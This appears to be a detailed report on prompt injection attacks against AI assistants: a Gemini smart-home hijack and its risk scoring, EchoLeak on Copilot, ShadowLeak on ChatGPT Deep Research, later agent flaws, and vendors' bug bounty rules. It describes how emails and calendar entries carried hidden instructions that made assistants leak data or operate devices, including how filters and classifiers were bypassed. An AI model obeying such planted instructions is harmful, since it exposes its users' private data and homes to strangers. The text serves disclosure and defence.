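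- Financial harm is negligible.
- Operational harm is minor, because the user can easily close the window.
- Safety harm is severe, because a burglar could climb in.
- Privacy harm is critical, because somebody could photograph the user at home.

The overall impact is therefore critical, and it comes from the photographer. The burglar alone would make it severe.

The researchers calculate likelihood as the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. They do this once for Gemini as they found it and once assuming Google has adopted mitigations they propose. These include checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules, asking the user before acting on outside data, and comparing what the assistant does with and without that data.

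| Factor | As found | With the proposed mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a PhD-level AI specialist) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
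| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Mean | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", which combines with a critical impact in the matrix to give a critical risk. A mean from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", which lowers the open window's risk to medium. The impact stays the same because the mitigations make the attack harder but don't make an open window less harmful.

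### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores in the first column have some support, because the researchers carried out the attack with ordinary equipment. They did not build the proposed defences and try to break them, so the scores in the second column are estimates. Nobody knows whether an attacker would need a cluster of processors or several months to get past those defences.

The result is also fragile, because the mean of 1.17 is just below the cut-off of 1.2. If any factor other than the window of opportunity, which is already at its maximum, were one point higher, the mean would be 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. The likelihood would become "moderately likely", and the risk from the open window would rise from medium to high. This would happen, for example, if the preparation took three weeks instead of several months.

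The researchers also give all five classes the same six scores, although the defences differ. They credit one mitigation, a limit on running several tools in a row, against the misuse of a calendar tool, and all five mitigations against device control. The identical scores are hard to explain, because they imply that an attacker needs as much expertise, equipment and time to get past one defence as to get past five.

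They may have been too pessimistic in leaving the score for user interaction at 2. One of their mitigations requires the user to approve risky actions, so an attack on a window would need that approval as well as an everyday question about the calendar. That should lower the score, and a 0 would bring the mean down to 0.83, well inside the "unlikely" band.

The six factors behind the "very likely" rating measure how easy an attack is. They leave out how many people want to carry one out and whether the victim owns a motorised window, so the rating isn't a homeowner's chance of being attacked. The paper also doesn't report how often the injections worked over repeated attempts. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* repeats a description of indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare", which is consistent with the rating because an easy attack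 can still be rare.

The impact grades also have problems. The safety scale uses the study's own scenarios as examples, with lights and boilers under "moderate" and an opened window under "severe", so the definitions settled those grades in advance. The scale describes switching off the lights as having a negligible effect on the physical environment but still grades it as moderate, and the matrix then makes it a high risk. The researchers expect no financial loss from the open window, even though they grade its safety impact as severe because a burglar might come in.

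These choices affect the paper's headline figure, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The text rates four scenarios as critical, two as very high and four as high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The paper probably got 73% from 11 of 15, because its summary table seems to list video streaming twice, once for the calendar version and once for the email version. Another mistake is that the paper lists the disinformation scenario as low risk, although the text grades its safety harm as minor, which the matrix would make a medium risk.

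Both slips are small, and the grading of the lights and the boiler matters more. If the researchers had graded the safety harm from each as minor, both would be medium risks and the share would fall to 8 of 14, or 57%. The percentage depends more on how the researchers graded harm than on Gemini, and the filmed demonstrations are much better evidence that Google had something to fix.

### The disclosure and Google's response

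The researchers reported their findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025 and told several Google employees directly. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations, which would have ended on 23 May. The two sides met online on 6 March, and on 26 June Google asked the researchers to include its response in their paper. According to Android Authority, the researchers presented the work in early August at Black Hat, a security conference, so Google ended up with more than five months.

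Google thanked the researchers and said their report had led it to speed up work already in progress on new defences. It said all users had these before the public disclosure. The defences included wider use of confirmations for sensitive actions such as device control, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions.

Google tested its repairs by rerunning the original attacks and numerous variations, and said the results confirmed that its defences were robust. This is better evidence than the paper's second set of scores because Google actually ran the attacks. But it gave no success rates, and outsiders cannot tell how many variations it tried or whether any worked.

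The paper's lower risk scores assess the researchers' own proposed mitigations, not Google's repairs, although the abstract says that they reassessed the risk "in response to deployed mitigations". The two sets partly overlap, most clearly in asking the user to confirm risky actions.

Google's response also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. Google may have meant that no criminal was known to have used them. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reported in June 2026 that researchers at SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, told Google about another weakness in August 2025 and that Google had patched it by mid-November.

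### Which physical effects a user can reverse

The researchers recommend that an assistant tell its user what it has done and offer a way to reverse it. For example, if Gemini has opened the windows, a button should appear that closes them. This would work well for a lamp but might come too late for a window.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were before an AI agent acted: there is a full record of the earlier state, the person in charge can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. The conditions are meant for software tools that edit files and databases, but they also work quite well for sorting the home devices by whether their actions can be fully undone.

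The lamp usually meets all three. Its owner knows it was off, can switch it off again, and has lost only a little electricity.

The owner can switch off a boiler but can't recover the energy it has used, and still has to pay the bill. For this reason, and because someone who is away might not notice for hours or days, Nassi and colleagues grade the financial loss from the boiler and the lights as minor. Money can make up for a gas or electricity bill, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that even an action that can be compensated for can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

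The window meets the first two conditions and may fail the third. The owner can close it, but that doesn't undo the harm if somebody has already climbed in or taken a photograph. As with a leaked email, nobody can make the person holding the photograph forget what it shows.

Time and the user's location therefore matter more for the window than for the lamp. A user in the living room would probably hear the motor and close the window within a minute, but the mobile app can operate a home from anywhere, so a user who checks the calendar on a train might not find the window open until that evening. Burglary still wouldn't be easy to plan, because the attacker cannot tell when the victim will next ask about the calendar or whether anyone will be at home.

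The assistant has one good chance to warn the user, because Gemini operates the device just after a reply, when the user is probably still looking at the phone. An on-screen confirmation request would reach the user at home or away. It would help less if the user says thank you and puts the phone away, or is driving and approves the request without reading it. The researchers also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, and they leave it out of their scores because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. A confirmation is safer for a distracted user, because the device does nothing until the user answers, whereas a countdown lets the action go ahead if the user doesn't respond.

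Other people in the home have fewer chances to intervene. A partner or lodger may notice that the boiler is running but has little reason to connect it with a calendar question on someone else's phone, and might assume the user turned it on deliberately and leave it on.

Google has kept adding to what its home assistants can do. Google (2026) announced in its January release notes for Google Home that automations could arm a security system, with "no disarm yet". Allowing only arming makes sense, because an attacker who disarms an alarm removes a protection, while arming it can cause a nuisance. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme can make a similar distinction because it classifies an action by the details of the request as well as by the tool.

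In March, Google announced that users could preheat a smart oven by voice. A rule that protects only locks and alarms would not cover an oven, although an oven heating in an empty kitchen could be more dangerous than an unlocked door. On its help page for the Gemini mobile app, Google says that home controls are for convenience only and tells users not to rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a request failed to start or stop. That advice covers commands that the user gave and Gemini did not carry out properly. It does not address an oven turning on when the user never asked for it.

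None of the 14 scenarios reached the top grade for safety, which the researchers reserve for threats to life, such as someone taking control of a car while the user is driving. Other researchers have begun to study machines for which that grade would be realistic. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes work led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie on AI systems that control physical machines and read text around them. They found that misleading text in the surroundings could hijack the decisions of autonomous systems. An attacker using this method would not need an email address or a calendar, and there might be no time to confirm or cancel a moving vehicle's next action.

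## Email leaked by Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT

In 2025 two security firms showed that one email could make a widely used assistant pass private information to a stranger. Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and called the flaw EchoLeak. Radware demonstrated it on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and called the flaw ShadowLeak.

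Copilot leaked data when the user's app displayed an answer, and Deep Research leaked it by opening a web page. Neither used a tool for sending email. Software has to send a request to load a picture or a page, and that request can carry information, so a product without a tool for sending messages can still complete the lethal trifecta.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching what that employee can see, including their mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and adding the results to the model's context. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reported that Aim had used an email to extract internal data.

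Anyone could send the email. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved the email as relevant. The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote private information into its answer in a form that made the employee's app contact an outside server when displaying the answer.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not need to open the message or click a link. The victim still had to use Copilot, and its search had to find the attacker's email. Ravia reports that the search found the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

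Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history, files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

The attack got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier that checked incoming content for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that let the app load images only from approved addresses. Copilot also left the malicious email out of the sources it cited, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Ravia notes that developers have few good collections of real injections for training classifiers to detect them.

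Aim calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Hardy's compiler had much the same fault, and Ravia similarly compares it to a program that has more privileges than its user. Willison (2025), in a blog post, saw less novelty in EchoLeak and described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two accounts are compatible because Ravia's claim of novelty is narrower. Earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious item or could extract only limited data.

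Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before the fix, as far as Aim knew, no setting or change in behaviour could have protected customers, so they depended on Microsoft for about four months.

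### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of ten (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated it 7.5 (high), according to the copy of the record in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database.

Microsoft and NIST both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines a score for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with a score for the harm. Both gave 3.9 for ease of exploitation, because the attack works remotely, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. NIST scored the harm at 3.6, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft scored it at 4.7 and multiplied the sum by 1.08, for a total of 9.3 after rounding up.

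The multiplier applies when a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach something that a different security authority protects. Microsoft decided that this had happened, but NIST disagreed. Microsoft's decision alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that the attack also slightly damaged data integrity, where NIST saw no damage.

Microsoft's decision on the multiplier seems the better one, since a stranger with no right to the documents obtained them through a component that was allowed to access them. NIST has a good case on integrity, because the demonstrated attack stole information but did not alter any. Ravia describes a complete compromise of data integrity, which goes further than either score.

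Both scores also depend on the "zero-click" label. If the scorers had counted the employee's question to Copilot as a required user action, the formula would have given 8.2 and 6.5. They could reasonably leave the question out, because asking questions is the normal use of the product.

The catalogue was designed mainly for software that customers install, so it fits a hosted assistant awkwardly. The entry lists no affected version. In November 2026, the GCVE copy still carried an automated forecast that gave the flaw a 7% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, higher than the forecasts for 94% of catalogued vulnerabilities. The forecast isn't useful, because the flaw had been fixed 18 months earlier.

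### ShadowLeak

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. A user gives it a topic, and it spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before writing a report. Those sources can include the user's Gmail account, if connected.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly that also started with an email, whose instructions could be invisible to a human reader. The attack ran when the user asked the agent to research that day's messages. The agent read the attacker's email with the others, collected personal details from elsewhere in the inbox, and used its own browsing tool to send them to the attacker's server. In the test, these were an employee's name and address from a message about human resources. The user did not approve any of this and saw no sign of the leak.

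Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests. The figure applies to the final version of the attack, which Babo and Nakibly developed after OpenAI's safeguards blocked several earlier versions. They also assumed that the inbox contained suitable personal details and that the user would ask about a related subject. The attack was reliable under those conditions, but would have succeeded much less often if emailed to a thousand strangers.

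Radware argues that the same pattern would work through other services that users can connect to Deep Research, such as Google Drive, Outlook and Teams. This is plausible, because all of them can contain text written by outsiders, but Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform for bug reports. According to its timeline, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) gives 3 September as the date of the fix. By Radware's more detailed timeline, the fix took six or seven weeks.

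| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Deep Research, connected to Gmail |
| Entry point | An email from any sender | An email from any sender |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question that led it to the email | Asked for research on their email |
| Data within reach | Anything in Copilot's context | Messages in the connected inbox |
| How data left | The user's app loaded outside content | OpenAI's servers opened a web address |
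| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) | Radware gives no score or CVE |
| Reported | January 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| Made public | 11 June 2025 | September 2025 |
| Known victims | None | None |

The ShadowLeak repair did not block every way to steal data from a connected inbox. Radware later found another flaw in ChatGPT, which it named ZombieAgent. According to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), attackers could have used the assistant's memory and its connections to other services to steal data and keep their access. OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025.

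### Whose computer makes the request

In EchoLeak, the leak began on the employee's device, when the app tried to load something in Copilot's answer. An employer can usually monitor that device, filter its web traffic and restrict what its browser may load.

EchoLeak would still have been hard to spot, because the app's request went to a Microsoft address on the approved list, and a company that uses Microsoft's software contacts such addresses all day. But the request passed through equipment the employer could inspect, so an investigator who knew what to look for might have found a record of it afterwards.

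ShadowLeak left the employer no such record, because OpenAI's servers read the email and contacted the attacker. The employer's network carried only the user's ordinary ChatGPT session. A Radware press release describes the attack as nearly impossible for business customers to detect because it leaves no evidence on their networks. The agent also showed the user nothing unusual.

The two channels also differ in where the data can go. The app can block images in an answer if they come from an unfamiliar address, as Copilot's did until the researchers found a way around the rule. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open. A research agent that could visit only approved sites would miss much of what its users want it to find.

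Radware concludes that leaks from a provider's servers are more dangerous and harder to mitigate. This is true for the customer, who has to rely on the provider to act. The provider is better placed because all of the agent's requests leave from the provider's own machines, where it can record them, block them or change the rules for every user at once.

Radware suggests that employers remove hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but expects this to be much less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated into misusing its inside access. It prefers continuously monitoring whether an agent's actions match what the user asked for. That would address the attack more directly, though Radware was developing a product to protect AI agents and had an interest in recommending such monitoring. In a case like ShadowLeak, the employer could monitor the agent this way only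 if OpenAI shared a record of its actions.

An employer can find out which assistants have access to its email. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, published a detection rule in September 2026 that raises an alert when someone grants an outside application permission to read a Gmail account. The alert shows where a leak could happen, but not whether anyone later attacked the assistant.

### Closing the exit

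Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak. They expect four of them to stop the final leak: a list of permitted addresses, strict rules on what the app may load, a controlled service that fetches images for the app, and human approval. They expect two others to fail at that stage, namely labels that mark outside text as untrusted and a rule that Copilot uses only internal sources by default. Measures that control what data can leave generally do better than those that try to keep the model from being misled.

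This fits Willison's observation that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but Reddy and Gujral's comparison is weak evidence. They refer to coverage in "our tests" but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also give the internal-sources rule a low mark, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

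The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a similar distinction made by the security firm Zenity. "Soft" boundaries, such as training, statistical filters and system instructions, make a bad action less likely. A "hard" boundary is a technical restriction that makes an action impossible, such as blocking image addresses in Copilot. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first versions of ShadowLeak but failed after the researchers kept trying, so Zenity's Bargury is too harsh in calling soft boundaries imaginary.

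Hard boundaries can also have gaps. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, January 2026) discusses a flaw in the AI assistant of Superhuman, an email service. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected instruction in one message made the assistant send an attacker content from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information. As in EchoLeak, the software correctly enforced its list of approved addresses, but the attacker could receive data through an address on that list. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

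### How strong the evidence of no victims is

Nobody has confirmed a theft through either EchoLeak or ShadowLeak. The evidence that none occurred is stronger for EchoLeak. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. In the CVE record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft's statement carries the most weight because the company runs the service and can search its own records, but it also has the most to lose from finding a victim.

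Insurance Journal reports that Radware's researchers said there was no evidence that ShadowLeak had been exploited, and a Radware spokesperson told The Record that the firm had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. This is very weak evidence that no attack took place, because by Radware's own account a customer would have had almost nothing to see, and Radware had even less access than a customer. OpenAI's records would be a much better place to look for signs of an attack.

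EchoLeak led to no confirmed breach, though some descriptions make it sound like an actual theft. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, and contrast it with earlier attacks that had led to no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak was "real-world" in the sense that Aim attacked a product that businesses were using. Microsoft, by contrast, understated EchoLeak in its CVE entry by grading the exploit as "unproven", although Aim had built a working one in January. Microsoft may have meant only that no attack code was in circulation.

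### Why a summary can be as damaging as the messages

The emailed summary in Google's reward table may be as serious as a copy of the inbox, even though it is far shorter, because most messages in an inbox are of no use to a thief. Someone who steals 20,000 emails has to search through delivery notices and meeting arrangements to find the few that matter, and may miss them.

Users want an assistant to search their messages, select the important ones and condense them, and it can do the same for an attacker before the data leaves. Reddy and Gujral explain that in EchoLeak, the injected instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its context. The attacker therefore did not need to know in advance what the company's secrets were.

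A summary can also reveal something that no single message states. Suppose a manager's inbox contains one email booking a meeting with a redundancy lawyer, another requesting a team's salaries, and a third postponing that team's office move. An assistant that summarises all three could tell a stranger that the team is about to lose its jobs.

The summary is also short, so it can leak through a channel that could not carry a whole mailbox. A security team that looks for large data transfers might not notice a few sentences.

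The original messages are still more useful than a model's account of them for some purposes. A model can leave out something important or get it wrong, and a blackmailer or a journalist would want the actual email as proof. But one accurate sentence is enough for a competitor who wants to know the price in a bid, or a burglar who wants to know when a family is on holiday.

### Why nobody can undo a leak

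Waghmare and Sufi's third condition for reversing an action is that no outsider has seen or received the result. A successful leak fails this condition as soon as the attacker's server receives the data. Microsoft and OpenAI could close the routes that the researchers had used, but this would not recover data that had already leaked. The victim also could not verify a thief's promise to delete the data, because the thief could easily have kept a copy.

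Victims can limit the consequences of some leaks by changing a stolen password or replacing a bank card, which makes the stolen version useless. They cannot change a medical diagnosis, and few people would move house because a stranger had learned their address. A company can bring forward an announcement that has leaked, but it cannot make the news confidential again.

All of this depends on the victim knowing about the leak. A missing calendar event may eventually reveal the attack, but a copied email stays in the inbox unchanged. If the leak came from the provider's servers, an employer may not be able to tell which messages went out, and would then have to treat everything the agent could read as exposed. That could mean warning every client who appears in the mailbox, even if the attacker received only one name and address.

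### Manus and other agents in 2026

Email was again the entry point in a finding about Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2 October 2026) reported that researchers at Salt Labs had found a way around the agent's guardrails, and described the possible consequences as disastrous. The article describes what an attacker could have done and is not evidence that anyone did it.

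Salt Labs is the research team of Salt Security, which sells security for AI agents. On 1 December it published a related finding about Model Context Protocol connections. *Salt Labs Research Shows How AI Integrations at Three Major Online Services* (2026) describes weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a victim's account after one click. An account takeover can be worse than a leaked summary because the attacker no longer needs the assistant to fetch anything.

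Researchers found problems in several other agents that year. In June, *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered a report that phishing had fooled OpenClaw, a personal agent. The report compared agents' naivety to people's. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in ten days. Their attacks included one on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, and one that poisoned an agent's memory. Constantin attributes all four to the same flaw. These reports show that researchers could still find weaknesses more than a year after EchoLeak, but the number of reports also depends on how many people were looking.

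Employers have less control over employees' personal agents than over Copilot, because the company buys Copilot and decides who may use it. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out that personal agents can reach work applications through permissions, passwords or access keys that employees supply, while staying outside the consoles companies use to manage approved agents. The employer may have no contract with the agent's provider and no right to see its records.

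OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that launched in 2026. Before connecting a work inbox to either, an employee would need to know which outside addresses the agent can contact and whether the employer could get a record of those contacts after a suspected leak.

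## Reports that firms did not accept as vulnerabilities

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak after researchers showed private data reaching an outside server. Firms did not accept some other reports about assistants as vulnerabilities. Google rejected one about hidden text, Microsoft closed four about Copilot, and Anthropic declined to change a design that could let a calendar entry run code on someone's computer. Going by their stated reasons, the firms did not deny the behaviour but disagreed with the researchers about whether it crossed a security boundary or who should have prevented it.

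### Hidden text in Gemini's summaries

According to BeyondMachines, the security company FireTail told Google on 18 September 2025 that Gemini would follow instructions written in characters that are invisible on screen. An attacker could put the instructions in an email or a calendar invitation, and Gemini would follow them when the user asked for a summary (Android Authority, *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw*, 2025).

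BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google declined to fix the Gemini issue and told FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating a person, as when a caller pretends to be from the bank. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google therefore left the responsibility with the user.

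Google's reason fits cases where Gemini only displays a false message, because the harm comes when the user believes it. But the usual advice for avoiding phishing is to read messages carefully, which doesn't help when the dangerous part is invisible and the user's own assistant repeats the false claim.

The word "only" is harder to defend, because invisible characters are one way to get text into a model's context, and what happens next depends on the assistant's tools. The instructions in ShadowLeak could also be invisible, and they led to a leak. Google could also have defended against the attack, since FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it, while DeepSeek and Grok did not.

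Microsoft had changed its mind about a similar report the year before. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot was open to attacks with hidden characters. Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He replied that the severity would not be low if the weakness were part of a longer attack, and got no response. On 10 February he filed a new report that demonstrated a complete attack, in which Copilot leaked sales data. Microsoft opened a case three days later.

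Microsoft's two answers are consistent if severity depends on the outcome the researcher demonstrates. But under that standard, the researcher has to build the whole attack before the firm takes much interest. That took almost four weeks in this case, and a less persistent researcher might have stopped after the first refusal.

### Four closed reports about Copilot

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly disclosed four Copilot reports that Microsoft had closed. According to a summary by TecnetOne, a vendor, two described prompt injections, one direct and one indirect, that exposed Copilot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The other two described how to bypass Copilot's limits on file uploads and how to run commands inside an isolated environment.

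Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Russell countered that Claude refused the same inputs, so the weakness must lie in how Microsoft checks inputs rather than in a general limit of language models.

The four findings are not security flaws, because Russell did not show that an attacker could use them to harm anyone. He is probably right that Microsoft could have done better, but a product can be worse than its rival without exposing anyone to an attacker. According to TecnetOne, OWASP does not consider exposing a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, though it can become a risk if the prompt contains secrets or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. Attackers can often infer those rules from the assistant's answers anyway.

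According to the security blog HackingPassion, Russell's disclosure came about a week before Microsoft patched Reprompt, another Copilot attack. Reprompt could leak a victim's files, location and conversation history after a single click. Microsoft evidently treated manipulation of Copilot as a flaw when an outsider got someone else's data. Its bounty terms still exclude system prompts.

### A calendar entry and Claude's desktop extensions

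LayerX, a browser security firm, published the most serious of the rejected reports on 9 February 2026. It concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, small packages that connect Anthropic's Claude to other software on a user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* describes how an attacker could take over the computer through a Google Calendar event. If the user vaguely asked Claude to look at recent events and deal with them, Claude could pass instructions from the calendar to another extension that could run commands with the user's full privileges.

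LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports a problem affecting 50 extensions. Anthropic decided not to fix it, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the extensions as a local development tool and said that users choose which ones to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that an attack requires the target to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised users to take the same care as with any third-party software.

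LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, but the score cannot settle the argument because it leaves out Anthropic's main point, that the user had to create the configuration the attack requires. Under the scoring rules, the scorer assumes that the product is already configured that way. As with EchoLeak, the score would also be lower if the user's request counted as an action. The score measures how severe an attack would be for someone with this setup, and LayerX and Anthropic may not disagree about that. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) says that Anthropic did not dispute the facts.

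### The published criteria

Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that any bug bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a different one.

| | Microsoft (Copilot bounty) | OpenAI (safety bounty) | Anthropic (public bounty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required impact | A security impact on someone other than the attacker | A harmful action by the victim's agent, or a leak of the victim's sensitive information | A vulnerability in Anthropic's infrastructure or code |
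| Reproducibility | Works on the latest, fully patched version | Works at least 50% of the time | Detailed steps and a working proof |
| Main exclusions | Leaked system prompts, content issues, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, social engineering |
| Reward | $250 to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection | Up to $7,500 | No general scale in the policy; $100 for a report that leads only to better documentation |

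Microsoft grades a prompt injection by what it achieves and how much the victim has to do. It rates the flaw "critical" if an attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating is "important", the next grade down. A separate entry covers attackers who only influence the output, and FireTail's finding would roughly fit there.

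The reward depends on the type of vulnerability reported as well as the grade. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for inference manipulation, $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays only the highest award, so a researcher whose injection leaks data has reason to emphasize the leak. Google's top rewards for comparable outcomes are higher.

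That program covers the consumer version of Copilot. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in the EchoLeak case, Microsoft ran a bounty from 17 February to 18 March 2026 that was open only to participants in a hacking event. The bounty excluded insecure agents that users had built and any flaw that Microsoft could address by changing only the documentation.

OpenAI has changed its position more than the other firms. A 2024 version of its bounty rules said that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of third-party prompt injection. The program accepts problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so OpenAI can pay for an injection without first deciding whether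 to call it a vulnerability. Staff can also move reports between this program and the older security program. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500, which requires a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue and clear recommended fixes.

The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker could keep trying until it worked. OpenAI also didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts the researcher must make. In a test of ten attempts, an injection with a true success rate of 40% would still reach five successes about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time.

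Anthropic's May 2026 policy does not mention prompt injection. The best clue to what the company would accept is how the policy treats Claude Code, a programming agent. Anthropic counts ways of bypassing the agent's permission request as vulnerabilities, and was working on a broad fix for them. But if a user turns on automatic acceptance of edits and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. Its answer to LayerX follows the same reasoning. Anthropic would have found the report much harder to reject if LayerX had made Claude run a command without asking on a machine where the user had required it to ask.

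Anthropic also runs a bounty for model safety, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's support page.

Each firm might judge a report like LayerX's differently. SecurityWeek says that OpenAI accepts flaws in connectors that attackers could use to cause material harm, so a similar attack on an OpenAI product could qualify if it worked at least half the time. Microsoft would probably rate the outcome as critical, then have to decide whether its exclusion for flaws "based on user configuration or action" applied.

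### Whether injection is itself a vulnerability

Firms that pay only for reports showing consequences can argue that a report should lead to a testable repair, and that nobody can test a repair for a model's general tendency to follow text. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. If this vulnerability alone counted as a bug, each of those products would have the same bug permanently, and its maker would learn nothing new from a report.

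A weakness can be a vulnerability even if nobody knows how to remove it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, but still calls it a class of vulnerability. The developers of an assistant can't stop the model from confusing instructions with data, but they need to know about this weakness when deciding what to connect to it.

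Critics argue that a company has designed its product badly if it knows strangers can manipulate its model and still lets the model run commands. An analyst or researcher quoted in Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier* compares the Claude extensions to a building with the door code 1234 and a door left unlocked for deliveries. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argues that each new guardrail treats a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that Copilot's access to a whole organisation's data makes injections so damaging.

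UC Today also concedes that this access is the product's main selling point. The firms' best reply is that if broad access combined with a manipulable model is a defect, then every useful assistant that reads email is defective. Calling the whole market defective doesn't help an engineer decide what to change first. Some customers will also knowingly accept the risk, especially developers who want an agent to work without interruption.

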